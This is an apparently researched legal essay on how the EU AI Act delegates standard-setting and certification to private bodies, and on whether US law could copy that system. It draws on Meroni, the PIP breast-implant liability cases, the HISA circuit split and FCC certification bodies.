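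Member states can bring these cases without showing that a decision affects them. A company or citizen must normally sue within two months and prove that the citation concerns them directly, and sometimes individually. That would be very hard for a job applicant whom an AI system rejects years after the citation. The applicant could instead sue in a national court and ask it to refer the citation's validity to the Court of Justice. Even then, EU judges usually overturn complex technical assessments only for obvious errors. Governments are therefore the most likely to challenge an AI standard as inadequate.

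### The Meroni limit on delegation

The EU doctrine closest to the American private nondelegation doctrine comes from Meroni, a case the Court of Justice decided in 1958. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, ran a fund to even out scrap metal prices. It left the calculation and collection of the fund's levies to two private-law bodies in Brussels with close ties to the steel industry. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested its bill, and the Court annulled it.

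The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion so wide that the recipient can make economic policy, because responsibility would then pass to someone the treaty did not choose. The High Authority had kept a right to refuse approval of the bodies' decisions, but the Court found this insufficient. *Meroni* is stricter on this point than *Consumers' Research*, in which agency approval was enough.

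The Court relaxed the rule in 2014, when it ruled on the United Kingdom's challenge to the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the legislation defined it precisely and courts could review its use. ESMA could act only temporarily, and only against cross-border threats to financial markets or stability that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. But the Court also stressed that ESMA was a public body created by the EU legislature, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private. CEN and CENELEC, like the bodies in *Meroni*, are private.

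No EU court has struck down a harmonised standard under *Meroni*. Defenders of the system say the rule does not apply to optional standards that the Commission itself decides to cite. The Court did not discuss *Meroni* in *James Elliott*, but the controls it listed there would also help answer a *Meroni* challenge. The Commission specified the product families and characteristics that the construction standards must cover. It approved CEN's work programme, received annual progress reports with the latest drafts, and checked the final texts.

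The Commission supervises the AI standards in much the same way, but it cannot check them against the same kind of measurement. Although it can ask CEN for a reliable way to measure the sulphur in a rock, no laboratory can measure whether an AI system's accuracy is "appropriate" or its errors are fairly distributed.

### Whether technical standards can settle fundamental rights

Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) that standards affecting fundamental rights require political judgements that private technical committees are badly placed to make. Product safety standards also involve value judgements, such as how much risk a toy may carry. The problem is harder with fundamental rights, because engineers who agree on every measurement can still disagree about what is fair.

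Suppose a bank uses an AI system to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. Among 1,000 applicants in group A, 400 would default, and among 1,000 in group B, 200 would. The system catches 80 per cent of the defaulters in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group would default. By both measures it treats the groups equally. Yet it wrongly flags 80 of the 600 reliable borrowers in group A, or 13.3 per cent, and only 40 of the 800 in group B, or 5 per cent.

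The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this follows from arithmetic:

share of reliable borrowers wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that would default, v is the share of flagged people who would default, and m is the share of defaulters that the system misses. If p differs between two groups while v and m are the same, the share of wrongly flagged borrowers must also differ, unless the system wrongly flags no one. A committee that requires equality on one measure therefore permits inequality on another. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but it cannot determine which inequality matters most.

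Supporters of standardisation reply that a standard can specify a process and leave value choices to the law. It could require the bank to test all three rates for each group, record the results and justify the differences, without setting an acceptable gap. This is a good answer to *Meroni*, because prescribing measurements and records is technical work that the Commission can review. EN 18286, the quality management standard, is mostly of this kind.

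A standard that set a maximum gap between groups would be more vulnerable, particularly if the Commission cited it without giving its own reasons for the figure. But the Court would probably look for a way to uphold it, perhaps by treating citation as the Commission's own decision, because a broad ruling against private drafting would cast doubt on thousands of other harmonised standards.

The process approach also has a drawback, because the AI Act does not specify which of the three rates should be equal. If the standard leaves this open too, the bank that profits from the system decides. An authority or court may later disagree with the bank's choice, but the Act lets the provider of a credit-scoring system carry out its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company has to examine the choice before the system goes into use.

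## How notified bodies certify AI systems, and whether US law could use them

### When a provider may assess itself

Most providers of high-risk AI systems will never deal with a notified body. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, credit and law enforcement, Article 43 of the AI Act requires "internal control" under Annex VI. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and verifies that it built the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, and nobody outside the company has to read the documentation unless an authority later asks for it.

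Biometrics is the exception. This category covers remote identification (picking people out at a distance by comparing them with a database), emotion recognition and systems that infer sensitive traits, but not verification, such as a phone confirming its owner's face. A provider may choose internal control only if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications for the essential requirements. Otherwise, it must use a notified body under Annex VII.

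Following EN 18286, the quality management standard, does not let a provider choose self-assessment, because that choice under Article 43 depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15. Unless the missing standards or common specifications are in place by 2 December 2027, new biometric systems will need outside assessment from that date. The speed of the private standards committees therefore determines how much work goes to notified bodies, which are also private.

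If a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Private certifiers therefore do not assess some of the most sensitive systems the Act covers.

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's own assessment procedure. A company selling software that reads medical scans, for example, usually needs a notified body under the medical devices regulation, and that body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows every relevant product standard. To skip it for high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

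The July 2026 amendments may reduce this second layer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, includes a new provision that allows the European Commission to limit AI Act duties where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties and products.

A certificate or self-assessment covers the system as the provider described it. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance or any change to the purpose for which it was assessed. Changes to a system that result from its learning after sale do not count if the provider set them out in advance.

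### How a company becomes a notified body

A would-be notified body applies to the notifying authority of its member state, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body. Under Article 31 it must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. It may not design, sell or advise on the systems it assesses. It needs enough competent staff of its own to judge the work of outside experts, and it must normally carry liability insurance.

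The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relied on other evidence. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the designation is justified.

The notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation if the body no longer meets the requirements or fails in its duties. The Commission can also investigate a body's competence and, if the member state does not act, withdraw the designation. A body that breaks the rules also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

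Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their notifying authorities, but the European Union acknowledged in its July 2026 amendments that national frameworks for conformity assessment were late. A country cannot designate notified bodies without a working notifying authority.

Medical devices show why certifiers fear a shortage. When the EU tightened its rules, existing notified bodies had to qualify again while manufacturers queued for new certificates. By October 2022, 17 months after the new regulation began to apply, the bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. The EU postponed the deadlines in 2023, in some cases to the end of 2028. Many of the same bodies will handle AI in medical devices, and they must compete with the providers they assess to hire people who understand machine learning.

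### What a notified body can do to a provider

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only if other ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient.

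If the system passes, the body issues a certificate valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five years for AI in products. If it fails, the body must explain why in detail. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

The notified body's power continues after it issues the certificate. It audits the provider periodically, and the provider must ask for its approval of any planned change that affects compliance. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time.

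Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against these decisions but does not say who must hear the appeal. The notified body must also report refusals and withdrawals to its notifying authority and to other notified bodies. Market surveillance authorities can act against a certified system that turns out to be dangerous, so a certificate does not bind the state. But these powers mostly correct certifiers who are too lenient. The Act gives no public authority an express power to overturn a refusal and issue the certificate itself.

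### The breast implant cases

Notified bodies are paid by the companies they assess, so leniency is the more obvious danger. The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had audited and approved PIP's quality system for years before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

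Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. Because PIP was insolvent, she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the switch if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations. The Court also held that the certification procedure exists to protect patients, but that national law determines whether they can claim compensation from a negligent certifier. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later.

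French courts reached a different result. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held them liable for negligence. French judges gave weight to PIP's records, which showed that it had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. Victims of the same fraud therefore had different chances of success depending on where they sued.

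By analogy, a body that certifies an AI system would not have to look for fraud at every provider, but it would have to investigate if, for example, users' complaints contradicted the provider's test results. Because Annex VII of the AI Act gives the body the data and the power to run tests, it would have a harder time than TÜV Rheinland arguing that examining the evidence was not its job. A person misidentified by a certified system could try to sue the body, but the outcome would depend on national law. The EU has since required unannounced audits for medical devices, whereas Annex VII requires only periodic ones.

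### The US split over private enforcement

American courts have instead asked what protects a company from a private certifier that is too harsh. The leading dispute concerns HISA, the horseracing law. The appeals courts agree that the private Authority's rule-making has been lawful since Congress amended the Act, but they disagree about whether its enforcement powers are lawful.

The Act lets the Authority investigate people in racing, demand documents, impose fines and sue in federal court. Anyone the Authority punishes can have the case considered afresh by an administrative law judge at the FTC, and then by the FTC itself. Either can suspend the penalty during the review.

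The Fifth Circuit struck down these enforcement powers in 2024, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2025 and told the court to reconsider it in light of *Consumers' Research*, the telecommunications fund case. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck them down again in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), in an opinion by Duncan. The Authority could search, fine and sue "without the FTC's say-so", and the court considered a review at the end too late. It contrasted HISA with securities law, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can take enforcement away from a private regulator.

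The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers six months earlier in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025). Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton reasoned that no penalty becomes final until the FTC has had a chance to review it. The FTC can also use its rule-making power to control enforcement in advance, for instance by requiring the Authority to get permission before it investigates anyone. The Authority had never used its power to sue, and had proposed a rule requiring FTC approval for lawsuits and subpoenas.

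Much of the disagreement arises because Oklahoma and the other challengers brought a facial challenge, which succeeds only if the law is invalid in every application. Sutton therefore needed only one lawful application to uphold the law, and he gave the example of a jockey caught on camera striking a horse too many times. The Authority would propose a penalty, and the FTC could review the whole case before the penalty became final. The Fifth Circuit stated the same test but treated the FTC's lack of control over the Authority's decisions to investigate and prosecute as a defect in the statute itself.

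The Fifth Circuit's view is strongest for searches and subpoenas, because no later review can undo a search. It is weaker for fines, which the FTC can suspend and cancel. *Consumers' Research* also treated a right to fresh agency review as a sign that a private body is subordinate to the agency, which supports the Sixth Circuit's view on penalties.

The federal government agrees that the circuits conflict. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the government's and the Authority's appeals from the Fifth Circuit and to hold Oklahoma's petition in the meantime. The Court has not yet decided the constitutional question. On 12 September the government's petition was still pending, and the docket-tracking site Supreme Court Report put the petition's chance of a hearing at 62 per cent, against about 4 per cent for an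 ordinary paid petition.

Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas company, has filed a separate petition that could matter more for private certifiers. It argues that the Authority's directors exercise so much federal power that they are subject to the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are chosen. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because the Authority counts as private under Supreme Court precedent. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Berry (2026) supports Gulf Coast's position in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*. If the Supreme Court agreed and extended the rule to certifiers, a US version of the AI Act could hardly use commercial companies to certify AI systems, because the government would have to appoint the people who run them.

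### A refused certificate in the EU and under a US copy

Suppose a company sells face recognition that compares football fans entering a stadium with a list of people banned from it. No standards for accuracy exist yet, so the company needs a notified body. The body finds that the system wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 fans from one group and 1 in 200 from another. At a match with 30,000 fans from the first group and 10,000 from the second, it would wrongly flag 30 people from the first and 50 from the second. The AI Act sets no maximum for these error rates. The notified body decides that the gap between them is too wide, attributes it to the training data and refuses the certificate.

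In the EU, the company would first use the notified body's appeal procedure. It could also complain to the notifying authority, which can investigate whether the body is competent and impartial. The company could sue in a national court, under contract or administrative law depending on the country. The EU courts could not annul the refusal directly, because a notified body is not an EU institution or agency. The company could also retrain the system and apply to another notified body, which would know about the first refusal.

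The company could gain another route later if the Commission cited standards covering all the essential requirements. It could then apply those standards in full and choose internal control. Article 43 does not expressly bar a provider from assessing itself after a notified body has turned it down. Until one of these routes succeeds, the company cannot lawfully sell the system in the EU.

If Congress copied this procedure, the government would argue that refusing a certificate is very different from enforcing HISA. A notified body cannot search an unwilling company, fine it or take it to court. The company chooses the body, signs a contract with it and can switch to another. The independence rules also bar a company's competitors from certifying it, so certification is less vulnerable than the standards committees to the due process objection in *Carter Coal*.

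These differences matter less once the statute makes the certificate a condition of selling, because a refusal then keeps a product off the market, which a fine does not. The closer American comparison is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), in which the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped a private securities regulator from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and the judges saw little use in a review that came afterwards. Withdrawing the certificate of a company that depends on one product would be very similar. Refusing a first certificate is a weaker case, since it ends no existing business.

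The Fifth Circuit would probably strike down an exact copy of the EU system because the private body's decision takes effect without any agency's approval. The government could point out that an agency can withdraw the body's designation, much as the SEC can discipline a private regulator. But withdrawal affects the body's future work and does not give the stadium company its certificate.

A US copy of the AI Act's system would also be vulnerable in the Sixth Circuit, at least if a company refused certification sued over its own case. Judge Sutton relied on the FTC's power to review decisions afresh and to rewrite the enforcement rules, and the AI Act gives the notifying authority neither power. A facial challenge would be harder to win, because a public authority would assess some of the systems covered, namely biometric systems for the police.

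Congress could fix most of this by letting a refused provider take its case to a federal agency with power to issue the certificate. It would have to go further than HISA on interim relief. Suspending a jockey's fine is enough to protect him during an appeal, but a provider whose refusal is suspended still has no certificate, so the agency would need power to grant a temporary one or would have to decide quickly. To satisfy the Fifth Circuit, Congress could make every refusal and withdrawal a recommendation that takes effect only when the agency signs it. That would be safest, but it would return to the government some of the work that private certifiers are meant to do.

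### Private certifiers that the US already uses

The FCC already relies on private certifiers for phones, wifi routers and other radio equipment. Congress expressly allowed this, and the certifiers, called Telecommunication Certification Bodies, have issued approvals since 2000. The FCC later stopped handling ordinary applications itself, so a manufacturer of equipment that needs certification must now go through one of these bodies. Before a body can issue approvals, an accreditor must check its competence, the National Institute of Standards and Technology must designate it if it is based in the United States, and the FCC must recognise it.

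So far this looks like the European system, but the FCC has more control over individual decisions. It can set aside a certification within 30 days, and its rules let it review everything the certifiers do. Certifiers may not waive a rule or take enforcement action, and they must ask the FCC for guidance before approving certain kinds of equipment.

The FCC's certifiers also have less to decide. A phone held against the head may not expose tissue to more than 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue, and a laboratory can measure that. If they had to judge whether a phone's radiation was "appropriate", the scheme would be much harder to defend. A US agency could bring AI certification closer to this model by setting numerical limits for error rates, though it would then have to make the choices about fairness that the AI Act leaves open.

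States have also shown interest in private AI verifiers. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm their systems caused. Such certification resembles the presumption of conformity more than a notified body's certificate, because a developer could still sell its product without it.

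The federal private nondelegation doctrine would not apply to such a state law, because the US Constitution's separation of powers does not govern how a state divides its own authority. State constitutions set their own limits, some of them strict. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to pay for killing boll weevils. Federal due process also binds the states, so a state that let AI companies certify or refuse to certify their competitors could face the objection that defeated the coal code in 1936.
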